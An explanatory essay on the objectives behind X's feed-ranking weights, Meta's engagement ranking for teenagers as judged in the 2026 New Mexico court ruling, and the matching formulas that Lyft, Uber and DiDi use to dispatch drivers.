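| Repost it | 1 |
| Like it | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Follow an external link | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Look at it, per second | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
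| Click "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Some users divided the weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who already have. X also said that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. On a typical post, then, the chance of a report lowers the score by less than half as much as the chance of a like raises it.

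According to X's documentation, the model uses a person's engagement history to determine "what content is relevant to you", and negative weights push down posts the user "would likely dislike". Relevance here means predicted engagement. None of the fifteen predictions X listed in May 2026 is a predicted survey answer of the kind YouTube uses. The closest to a stated preference is the predicted chance that the user will click "Not interested". X seems to survey users sometimes, since its code reserves the twelfth position in the feed for a survey when there is one.

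A reply was worth 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026, which should reduce the advantage of posts that start arguments. X made a change in the opposite direction in July 2026, when it began to favour posts by "mutuals", people who follow the viewer and whom the viewer follows back (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). The published code does this by raising the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutuals.

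Two posts by accounts a user follows can show how the changes interact. One is a joke, and the other is an insult aimed at a political party. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the first two scores count only likes and replies.

| | Joke | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of "Not interested" | 0% | 0.02% |
| Score with 2023 weights | 0.047 | 0.078 |
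| Score with August 2026 weights | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| The same, including "Not interested" | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| The same, if both authors are mutuals | 0.060 | 0.101 |

The lower weight on replies narrows the gap, and a one-in-5,000 chance of "Not interested" is enough to put the joke first. If the authors are mutuals, the insult returns to the top by a wide margin. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score had the same problem because it rewarded conversation between friends without distinguishing whether they were being pleasant or quarrelling.

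X has kept adjusting the formula. By Mick's reading of the code in early December 2026, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708. In November X had also created labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to the code, a labelled post earns nothing for the action it fishes for, but Mick could not confirm that X had switched this on. He also found a rule that X had written but not switched on, which would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they attract more than seven reposts per hundred likes. X calls this "negativity". It would be a crude measure, since people also repost appeals for missing children, but it suggests that X's engineers regard some kinds of engagement as a bad sign.

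New weights may not be enough to solve the problem. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that any weighted sum lets one action substitute for another. With the 2023 weights, a 27% chance of a like counts as much as a 1% chance of a reply. Li and Gao class likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Among tweets from the 2024 American election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement when the tweet linked to a low-credibility site and 46% when it linked to a high-credibility one.

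Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated how tweets would spread under different formulas. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets, and sometimes increased it. Reducing a tweet's score unless the system predicted enough replies and quotes was more effective. In the simulation, this threshold moved exposure away from low-credibility sources without lowering total engagement.

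The description of replies as "thoughtful" is doubtful. On Facebook, extra weight on comments gave publishers and political parties a reason to provoke people, and an angry reply takes as much typing as a considered one. Li and Gao measured the credibility of the sites that tweets link to, not the tweets' tone, so their threshold might reduce false news without reducing insults. Their simulation also can't show how users would respond once they learned that a post needs replies to spread.

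All of this assumes that the published code is the code X runs, and Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders generally can't confirm this. In July 2026, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the running system.

### Moving users from one feed to the other

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, Nature, 2026) used an experiment to test how the feed affects its readers, which can't be learned from published weights. The researchers worked independently of X, according to Nature Asia (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, surveyed them before and after, and recorded the content of their feeds with a browser extension.

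People who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with the platform, as Twitter's own tests would predict. They also adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm had shown them more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer by traditional news outlets. But switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed.

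The asymmetry makes sense if the algorithm works partly by changing whom people follow. A user who starts following an activist because of the algorithmic feed will still see that activist's posts after switching to the chronological one, so switching the algorithm off doesn't restore the feed the user would have had without it.

The 2020 Facebook experiments removed the ranking from the feeds of people who had used it for years and found no detectable change in polarisation. On X, removing the ranking also had little effect, but turning it on had a measurable effect. Facebook's null result therefore can't show that its ranking had never influenced anyone. The comparison with X doesn't establish that it had, because the platforms, years and outcomes differ, and a shift towards conservative priorities is not the same as greater hostility between parties.

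The X experiment measured how the algorithm affects users' political views, but not whether users mind the effect. Somebody who became more conservative after reading persuasive posts might be glad of the change. The ranking has no term for a user's political views, so X's objective leaves out this shift, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared users' feeds with their basic values. The researchers asked 715 X users to complete a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which range from humility to hedonism, and assessed which values the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds expressed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts that agreed with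 them. The researchers' explanation, reported in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the platform treats that engagement as a sign that they want more.

People may want to see posts that conflict with their values. A committed pacifist, for example, may want to know what generals are saying. The audit's direct question is better evidence of what users want to see, and their answers were slightly favourable for the timeline as a whole. The two studies agree more closely about politics, where posts that conflict with the reader's values are probably common.

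The "Following" feed is also becoming a less reliable baseline. X began ranking it by algorithm in November 2025, according to a news report cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026). From then on, a study that treats "Following" as simply a record of users' own choices would be comparing one ranked feed with another.

### Letting users state what they value

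Rating individual posts is laborious, and few people do it. An alternative is to ask people about their values once and have software apply the answers to every post. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X using the same 19 values. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the system scores the post by combining those labels with weights that users set directly or through a questionnaire. This is still a value model, but its weights apply to what a post expresses rather than to what the reader will do.

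Suppose a user gives "caring" a weight of 2 and "achievement" a weight of −1. A post thanking a nurse might express caring at a strength of 3 and achievement at 0, for a score of 6. A post boasting about a promotion might express caring at 0 and achievement at 4, for a score of −4. Under X's formula, the boast could rank higher if the system predicted that the user would reply to it.

The researchers tested the system in two experiments with 141 and 250 people. In one, they took each participant's priorities from a questionnaire. In the other, participants moved the controls themselves and watched their own feed change. Participants then saw two versions of their X feed, one ranked by their values and one in X's original order, and had to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

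The value-ranked order was almost unrelated to X's. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two orders was 0.06, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). This means that the two rankings put a random pair of posts from the same feed in the same order only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The experiments show that people can recognise their stated values in a feed, but not that they would be happier with it or keep using it. Someone might value humility in their friends but not want to read about it on X. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues respond that psychologists have found that people's general value priorities predict their behaviour in many settings, from voting to cooperation. They also point out that when participants could set the controls however they liked, they often chose settings that matched their personal values.

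Neither experiment had engagement as its outcome, so they don't show how much engagement X would lose by replacing its feed's entire order, which is probably what would matter most to the company. The paper cites early evidence that ranking posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes lower produced no measurable loss of engagement. However, that change affected only a small class of harmful posts, and reordering the whole feed could reduce engagement much more.

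Other designs let people describe the feed they want or build it themselves. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users subscribe to different ranking algorithms, and outside tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let them write their own. In 2026 Bluesky also launched an app that uses AI to customise a user's feed. With free text, users can express wishes that no list of 19 values contains, such as "less about my old employer". But the system then has to work out what they mean and how they would trade one wish against another. Someone who asks for "more good news", for example, may want cheerful stories or reliable journalism.

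*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the quality of news people said they wanted with the quality of the posts they engaged with in a mock feed. The participants, recruited in late 2024, were Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. The study measured quality using the company NewsGuard's reliability ratings of news sites. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources.

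The researchers then interviewed 20 people who showed this gap and asked them to design a news feed for an invented person. The participants prioritised accuracy and diversity but also included entertaining posts and posts relevant to that person's life. The resulting feeds had more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and the participants rated them as more satisfying.

The study had participants design for somebody else to reduce the temptation to give respectable answers about themselves. This may have introduced a different bias, since people often choose more wholesome things for others than for themselves. Participants judged the feeds' quality and satisfaction but did not have to use them day to day, so the study can't show whether the invented person would have read the news or looked for gossip.

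The study also can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people for not having one. Its interviews are more useful for understanding how people explain the gap. Participants mostly attributed it to the feed, saying that they wanted quality but the algorithm prioritised engagement. They may be right, but in the mock feed they chose for themselves from both reliable and unreliable posts.

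## Instagram and Facebook for teenagers: courts and regulators confront an engagement objective

Facebook, YouTube and X chose their own objectives and decided when to revise them. In August 2026, a New Mexico court considered whether to change one of Meta's. Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that the company's pursuit of engagement on Instagram and Facebook was harming the state's teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to limit how long teenagers use the apps, but he did not order it to change the ranking formula.

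*Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) describes the undercover operation that led to the case. In 2023 state investigators created a profile of a 13-year-old girl, and adults soon sent it images, messages and solicitations. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta that December.

### A jury's penalty and a judge's order

In the first of the trial's two phases, in March 2026, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks of its apps. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the apps because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. They counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000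 for each, or $375 million in all. Because the penalty was for failing to inform people, Meta could in principle have avoided it by warning them properly, without changing its formula.

In May the judge sat without a jury to decide whether the apps were a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. New Mexico courts had earlier applied the term to a smoky junkyard and to a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater. Meta's lawyer, Alex Parkinson, asked whether bars are a public nuisance because drinking leads to fatal car crashes. In his opening statement, quoted by First Amendment Watch, he argued that injured users should bring personal injury cases instead.

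Meta also compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could order a factory to stop its emissions and clean up but could not close it or take over production. The judge accepted the comparison and applied it against Meta, treating posts and advertisements as the factory's product and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. Schools, hospitals and the police deal with much of this harm, and Meta's ranking score leaves out their costs. An assistant principal in Albuquerque, for example, testified about a pupil who stayed in the bathroom instead of going to class because somebody was sexually exploiting her.

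### What Meta's own researchers had written

The judge relied heavily on internal documents. A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and listed notifications, comments, follows and likes among the things that kept them coming back. One graphic had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent".

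A team would expect to see that effect in a short A/B test. But in Facebook's year-long test, sending more notifications eventually lowered engagement. If teenagers on Instagram respond the same way, Meta would lose less than the graphic implies by sending fewer notifications.

The same presentation explained that the parts of the brain responsible for judgement, planning and foresight mature last, which leaves teenagers "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a given video is probably more moreish for a 14-year-old than for an adult, so session length is a worse guide to how much the 14-year-old benefits. Yet a June 2023 presentation noted that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". In August 2022, Meta's researchers had found that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use,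 and that 7.4% used it late at night, when it was probably replacing sleep.

Instagram and Facebook recommend people as well as posts. In a June 2019 test, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes. In 2020 an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, testified that a product that is very good at connecting people with their interests will also do so for an adult whose interest is little girls. This could have happened without anyone at Meta intending it, because an objective that counts responses also counts a groomer's click on a suggested account as a success.

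### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The State's main statistical witness, Zachary Ward, used New Mexico's 2023 survey of school pupils to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with any mental health concern, which implies that roughly half of all children that age had one. His estimates of the share of cases caused by social media ranged from 15% for short sleep to 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

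Epidemiologists call such figures *attributable fractions*. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pupils who use social media have symptoms of depression, compared with 200 of 1,000 otherwise similar pupils who don't use it. Social media then accounts for 100 of the 500 cases, or 20%. But lonely pupils may be both more likely to use social media and more prone to depression. If this explains half of the extra cases, the fraction falls to 10%. Ward adjusted for the other causes that the survey recorded, but no survey records every cause.

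Meta called three experts who testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. The judge found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete and the other three experts' approach too restrictive. He preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including what doctors and teachers had seen and the psychologist Jean Twenge's testimony about experiments in which people who cut down on social media became less lonely and depressed. He also pointed out that none of the three regularly treats patients. This objection is weak because treating patients is a different skill from judging statistical studies, and Ward's own field is computational decision science.

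A civil court has to decide on the evidence it has, so the judge could reasonably reject a demand for definitive proof. His conclusion that social media contributed substantially to the problem is also easier to support than Ward's exact percentages. Blaming Meta in particular requires further evidence, because more teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily. In a 2024 survey of American teenagers, 73% used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The judge relied here on school staff, who said Instagram caused them the most trouble, and on the importance of personal relationships on Meta's apps.

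The evidence is weakest on what should replace the engagement objective. Ward estimated the effect of social media as a whole, so a court can't use his figures to estimate how much illness a different ranking formula would prevent. Evidence about single features is also likely to be weaker than evidence about the whole, because the features affect children in combination. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, makes this point in the Associated Press report *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). The 2020 Facebook experiments compared ranking formulas, but on adults and mainly for their political effects.

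### A cap, a curfew and hidden likes

The $567 million will pay to remedy the harm, mostly by treating young people. The State had asked for $953 million, according to *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta* (Bowling, 2026). Its expert had planned for 15 years of spending, but the judge cut this to five because a longer plan would pay for harm that doesn't yet exist. He also reduced the sum to account for other companies' share of the blame.

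Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, PPC Land reports, so the fund amounts to less than one day's advertising revenue. The payment is also a fixed sum, which gives Meta's teams a reason to discourage teenagers from using its apps after midnight only if they fear further lawsuits. If Meta had to pay for every hour of that use, its teams would have a reason to discourage it even without that fear.

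The judge also ordered direct limits for users under 18 in New Mexico, to last five years:

| Measure | Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Time cap | At most 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | None stated |
| Notification curfew | No push notifications from 10 pm to 7 am, or from 8 am to 3 pm on school days | Messages from people the user is connected to; urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | A parent or guardian may allow them |

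The cap works out at about three hours a day. According to Meta's data, the heaviest 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month, so they would lose at least 55 hours. A teenager who spends two and a half hours a day on the apps would lose nothing, and one who spends ten hours a day would reach the limit only after nine days. Teenagers who reach it could switch to TikTok.

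Bursztyn and colleagues found that many students stay on an app because others are there. A cap that covers everyone therefore has an advantage over a personal time limit, because a teenager has less to miss if the cap takes their heaviest-using friends offline too.

Meta can still rank posts by predicted engagement within the 90 hours. The cap limits one harmful quantity without changing the objective, like a guardrail metric set by an outsider. It also gives Meta a reason to earn more from each permitted hour, such as by showing more advertisements.

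On a school day, the curfew still allows notifications for eight hours, and it doesn't stop a teenager who is already scrolling at eleven at night. Messages from friends, which may be the hardest notifications to ignore, are exempt. Hiding like counts removes a public measure of popularity, though Meta can still use the likes in its ranking. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Huamani and Schuettler that she welcomed this change but was disappointed that the judge had left autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and infinite scroll in place.

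All of this may be delayed, because Meta has said it will appeal, and if it posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends.

### Why the judge left the formula alone

The State wanted Meta to optimise minors' recommendations for "integrity" instead of engagement. Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could ask users more often what they truly value, give less weight to impulsive behaviour, or measure value over longer periods than in its usual short experiments. Another computer scientist asked the judge to require Meta's formula for minors to prioritise safety as much as engagement (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta's Algorithm Needs Revamps, Judge Hears In $3.7B Trial*).

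The judge rejected the State's requests as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". In a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Warns It May Exit New Mexico*, Meta had similarly called many of the State's terms "hopelessly vague" and said that an order based on them would deny it due process.

An example with invented numbers shows why "as much as" is hard to enforce. Suppose Instagram predicts how engaging and how safe each post is for a 15-year-old, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and must choose between a stunt video and a friend's drawing.

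| | Stunt video | Friend's drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Predicted safety | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.70 | 1.38 |
| Sum after dividing each prediction by its typical spread | 49 | 51 |

With equal weights, the stunt video ranks above the drawing, but safety hardly affects the order because almost all posts score close to 1 for it. If engagement typically varies by 0.2 between posts and safety by 0.02, dividing each prediction by its spread gives the two equal influence, and the drawing ranks higher. Meta could defend either formula as weighing safety "as much as" engagement. Better drafting could settle which formula to use, but the court would still have to decide what counts as safe and whether Meta's predictions of it were accurate.

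Before the second phase ended, the judge said he would be hard to persuade to become "a one-person legislator, judge and executive branch enforcer", according to *New Mexico seeks child safety restrictions on Meta apps and algorithms*, a news report reposted by the Canadian privacy group FIPA. In his ruling, he compared the State's plans for the algorithm to putting a factory in receivership. He also refused to appoint the independent safety monitor the State had requested because, in terms of that comparison, the monitor would have decided which pollutants to test, how much of each was acceptable, and whether the factory should make something else.

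The judge's other reasons were legal. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power over speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. He decided that Section 230 did not stop the State from holding Meta responsible for a harmful design, since the case was about the design and not about anyone's posts. But an order about ranking, the central part of that design, would directly change how posts appear, and he concluded it would probably violate both laws.

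These two legal obstacles are in tension. To show that Section 230 did not protect Meta, the judge cited a federal appeals court's decision that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own "expressive activity". If ranking is Meta's own expression, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230, which covers other people's content, should matter much less. The judge relied on both laws without resolving that tension.

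He also worried that restricting autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations only at Meta could unfairly hurt the company's ability to compete, since these features are common across the industry. Push notifications and like counts are common too, but he considered them the features least connected with content. He gave no such explanation in his ruling for the time cap, which stops a teenager from reading or posting anything after 90 hours.

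The judge did restrict one kind of recommendation. Meta may not recommend the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to them, however likely the adult is to respond. The rule can be stated in one sentence, and inspectors could check it with test accounts. It forbids a particular result without changing the system's general goal, which is probably why the judge could accept it.

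### Is a feed speech?

Meta argues that its feeds are a form of expression. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which challenges a California law on feeds, describes them as the work of employees who develop its content policies and design the algorithms that select posts. This fairly describes some ranking decisions. When Meta demotes a false claim about vaccines, it judges content as a newspaper editor would.

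The State's proposal would have involved the government in such judgements, because "integrity" at Meta means limiting harmful content, and a court that ordered a feed to optimise for it would need some view of which posts are harmful. An order to demote posts about eating disorders could make advice from people who had recovered harder to find. The judge noted that social media helps members of marginalised groups find support they may lack offline.

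The argument is weaker for engagement weights. Facebook's points for comments, for example, did not depend on what a comment was about. A rule against ranking minors' feeds by predicted watch time would change what minors see without referring to any subject or opinion. Legislators who want to change the objective may therefore have a better chance by restricting the signals a platform uses than by telling it which posts to favour.

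PPC Land reports that on 5 August 2026, the day before the New Mexico ruling, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech. That decision does not bind a state court in New Mexico. If higher courts agree with it, one of Biedscheid's reasons for leaving the formula alone will be much weaker, though the problem of vagueness will remain.

Torrez called the New Mexico ruling "historic" but complained to KANW (2026), a public radio station, that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do. The judge also wrote that rules for industry-wide features should come from legislatures and the executive. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* contrasts the court's requirements, many of which are rigid, with the more flexible, risk-based duties that bills such as the Kids Online Safety Act would impose. Flexible duties can more easily reach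 the engagement objective, but they leave more room to dispute whether a company has complied.

### Los Angeles, the other states and Brussels

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury also found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to children, and Meta appealed. The case was a personal injury suit, the route Parkinson had recommended to injured users. Damages can make a harmful design expensive, especially if many similar cases follow, but the company still has to work out what to build instead.

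In August 2026 Meta also reached a settlement with a group of states. It provides for payments, time limits, an optional feed that is not personalised, and confidential audits. Because the company has agreed to the terms, a settlement can include changes to the feed that a judge might hesitate to impose. But the personalised feed remains the default for teenagers, with the same objective, and few people ever change such settings. Confidential audits may help the states enforce the agreement, but they won't let parents or independent researchers judge whether the changes work.

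The European Commission has come closer to challenging the engagement objective itself. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 10 July 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations affect users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thinks Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks, and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

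The Commission doesn't have the New Mexico judge's problem of singling out one company, because it had already reached a similar preliminary finding about TikTok in February, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*. But "less engagement-oriented" is no more precise than "integrity", and Meta could literally satisfy the Commission's wording by cutting the weight on comments from 5 to 4.9. A regulator can begin with a general demand and work out the details with the company, whereas a court order must specify in advance what would count as disobeying it. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, describes the Commission's legal basis as contestable and the decision as largely strategic and symbolic.

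### Would "Better Feeds" satisfy the judge?

*Better Feeds*, a report by Moehring and colleagues, proposes specific requirements to address criticism of engagement ranking. Platforms would publish the inputs and weights of their ranking formulas and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. They would run long experiments and publish the results. They would also offer feeds that optimise for *long-term user value*, meaning what people want when they reflect and look ahead, and minors would get such a feed by default.

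Publishing the weights would meet the judge's demand for something objective and measurable, and X's release of its working weights shows that a large platform can do it. Publication wouldn't change the order of posts, so it would avoid his objection to changing how content appears, though Meta might argue that the government was forcing it to speak. If Meta had published separate weights for teenagers and adults, parents could have learned what its staff already knew in 2023, that engagement played an especially large part in ranking for teenagers. But disclosure alone wouldn't establish which weights are acceptable.

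The long experiments would also be easy to check. A court could order Meta to exempt a random group of teenagers from nearly all design changes for a year, then publish how their late-night use and satisfaction compared with everyone else's. This would help fill the largest gap in the New Mexico evidence by separating the effect of Meta's design changes from the effect of social media as a whole. However, it would not measure harm from features that existed before the experiment began. It would also miss effects that spread through a school, because pupils in the exempt group would share classrooms with pupils outside it.

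The default for minors is the proposal that would change the objective, but it would fail the judge's test if it were written only as an instruction to optimise for "long-term user value". To be enforceable, it must also specify how to measure that value and what level is required.

To improve the detection of child sexual abuse images, the judge ordered Meta to report its current detection rate for new images and raise it by at least 5% by the end of the five years. A court or legislature could set a similar target for problematic use. If 18.3% of teenage users show signs of it, a 5% reduction would bring the figure down to about 17.4%. Meta could choose how to meet the target, for example by sending fewer notifications or giving less weight to watch time. It might still object that it could not do so without changing its ranking, but nobody would be telling it how to order posts.

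A target like this would also become a proxy. If Meta ran the survey, it could improve the figure by rewording the questions or surveying fewer of its heaviest users, so someone independent would have to run it. The judge rejected the State's proposed monitor because its powers were too broad, but he also said that a factory monitor usually measures known pollutants and reports whether they are within set limits.

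## How ride-hailing dispatch chooses who gets the trip

The New Mexico judge wanted "objective and measurable" requirements, which are hard to write for a social media feed. Ride-hailing companies, by contrast, can record how long each rider waits, how long each driver sits idle and what each trip pays. If their dispatch software ignores one of these, it is usually not because the company couldn't measure it.

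### One batch, two assignments

Uber at first matched each rider immediately with the closest available driver. Uber says on its website that this left some riders with long waits, so it now collects requests and available drivers for a few seconds, then matches them all at once.

Suppose two drivers, D1 and D2, are free when two riders, R1 and R2, request trips a few seconds apart. The table shows how many minutes each driver would take to reach each rider.

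| | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 | 3 |
| D2 | 4 | 9 |

If the software serves R1 first and sends the nearest driver, D1 goes to R1 and D2 drives nine minutes to R2, for a total of 11 minutes. If it considers both requests together, it sends D2 to R1 and D1 to R2, for a total of 7 minutes. R1 then waits two minutes longer, and R2 waits six minutes less.

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give the general form that Lyft, Uber's main American rival, uses every few seconds:

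maximise the sum of w(i, j) × a(i, j)

Here w(i, j) is a weight for matching rider i with driver j, and a(i, j) is 1 if the software makes that match and 0 if it doesn't. No rider or driver can be in more than one match. To minimise pickup time, a company could set each weight to a large fixed number minus the pickup minutes. Without the fixed number, the software would get its best score by matching nobody.

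When few drivers are free, the nearest may be far away. Drivers who spend longer reaching each rider serve fewer riders, which leaves even fewer drivers free. Economists call this a "wild goose chase". Batching helps to prevent it, but a longer pause before matching leaves riders not knowing who will collect them or when, and some will look for another way to travel. *Timing the Match* (2025) proposes varying the pause throughout the day to minimise total waiting.

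Now suppose R1's trip pays £6, R2's pays £20, and drivers keep the whole fare. Suppose also that D1 has already earned £90 today and D2 has earned £40.

| Assignment | Total pickup time | D1's earnings today | D2's earnings today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 to R1, D2 to R2 | 11 minutes | £96 | £60 | £36 |
| D1 to R2, D2 to R1 | 7 minutes | £110 | £46 | £64 |

Software that minimises pickup time picks the second assignment, and software that equalises income picks the first. The two trips together bring in £26 whoever drives them, so software that maximises total fares could pick either. The same matching method can serve all three objectives with different weights. A company can also change objective during the day. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) evaluates its software by pickup distance in quiet periods,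 when it prioritises the passenger's experience, and by drivers' total income at busy times.

### Counting where the trip ends

A driver who drops someone at a busy station will probably find another passenger soon, while one who ends up in a remote suburb may drive back empty. To account for this, Lyft, Uber and the Chinese company DiDi estimate the value of having a free driver at each place and time.

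Lyft defines this value as what an average driver there will earn over the following hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am, and one earns $300 before logging off and the other $150, the value is $225. After each match, the software moves its estimate of the starting point's value slightly towards the fare plus the estimated value of the destination. If drivers sit idle somewhere, the value of that place falls. Lyft makes these corrections continuously, while Uber retrains its model every week, according to Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*.

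Leaving out a discount for later earnings, Lyft's weight for a match is:

weight = expected fare + (1 − chance of cancellation) × (value of destination − value of driver's current location)

In Chicago Booth's *Hiring Is a Headache*, the researcher Amy Ward describes a case in which a rider requests a trip just before a nearby concert ends. The closest driver is two minutes away and another is four minutes away. Suppose the fare is £10 and nobody cancels. A free driver is worth £25 at the destination, £30 beside the concert hall, where the closest driver is, and £22 on the other driver's street. The weights are 10 + 25 − 30 = £5 for the closest driver and 10 + 25 − 22 = £13 for the other. The software sends the second driver, and the closest one stays near the crowd about to come out.

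The same calculation can decide which rider has to wait. Suppose one driver is free, at a location worth £20, and two people want trips. One would pay £12 to go to a suburb worth £15, and the other would pay £8 to go to a station worth £25. The weights are £7 and £13, so the software chooses the cheaper trip. Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, warn that this sort of efficiency can reinforce itself. If people in quiet areas get worse service, they make fewer requests, and the software then becomes even less likely to send drivers there.

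Location values matter much less when there is a driver for every rider. In the example with D1 and D2, either pairing moves drivers from the same two places to the same two destinations. Pickup time would still matter, because riders are more likely to cancel after a long wait and later earnings count for less.

DiDi's formula includes a separate term for pickups. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) multiply the chance that a trip will be completed by a weighted sum of the fare and the change in location value, minus a penalty for something like pickup distance. They put each part on a scale from 0 to 1 and used simulations to find the best weights for a target such as total driver income. In one large city, the best weight on pickup distance was never more than 0.004. In another, where riders cancelled more often, it rose from 0.22 to 0.55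 over the day. An income objective therefore gives the company little reason to shorten long waits if riders put up with them.

### What the live tests gained

An ordinary A/B test would not work here, because riders in both groups would share the same drivers. The companies instead run *switchback* tests, in which a whole city alternates between the old software and the new. At Lyft, most measures took two or three hours to settle after each switch, since the new software could move drivers around the city only by giving them trips. Azagirre and colleagues therefore had to run each version for more than four hours at a time, which is unusually long, and continue the test for a month.

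| Company | What the new software added to each match | Change in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft | The driver's expected future earnings | Requests with no driver available −13%; rider cancellations −3%; five-star ratings +1% |
| Uber | The driver's expected future rewards from trips, with idle time worth zero | Driver earnings +0.52%; rider cancellations −2.2% |
| DiDi | The driver's expected future fares | Total driver income +1.34%; completed requests +0.42%; accepted requests +0.30% |

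Lyft says its dispatch software maximises drivers' long-term earnings and describes the result as a rare gain for everyone. Its published results include more than $30 million a year in extra revenue for the company but no figure for drivers' pay. The formula treats the fare as the driver's earnings, which is accurate only if Lyft keeps a constant share of it.

The results behind DiDi's average varied across its five test cities. Income rose by almost 2% in one large city and fell by 0.7% in a smaller one, where riders also completed fewer of the trips they requested. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that small cities have too few drivers and requests at any moment for planning ahead to help. After DiDi launched the software fully in one city, a major performance measure rose by 5.35% relative to comparison areas, but DiDi did not choose that city at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement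 Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the reliably measured gains at about one percent and notes that the matching software was already good.

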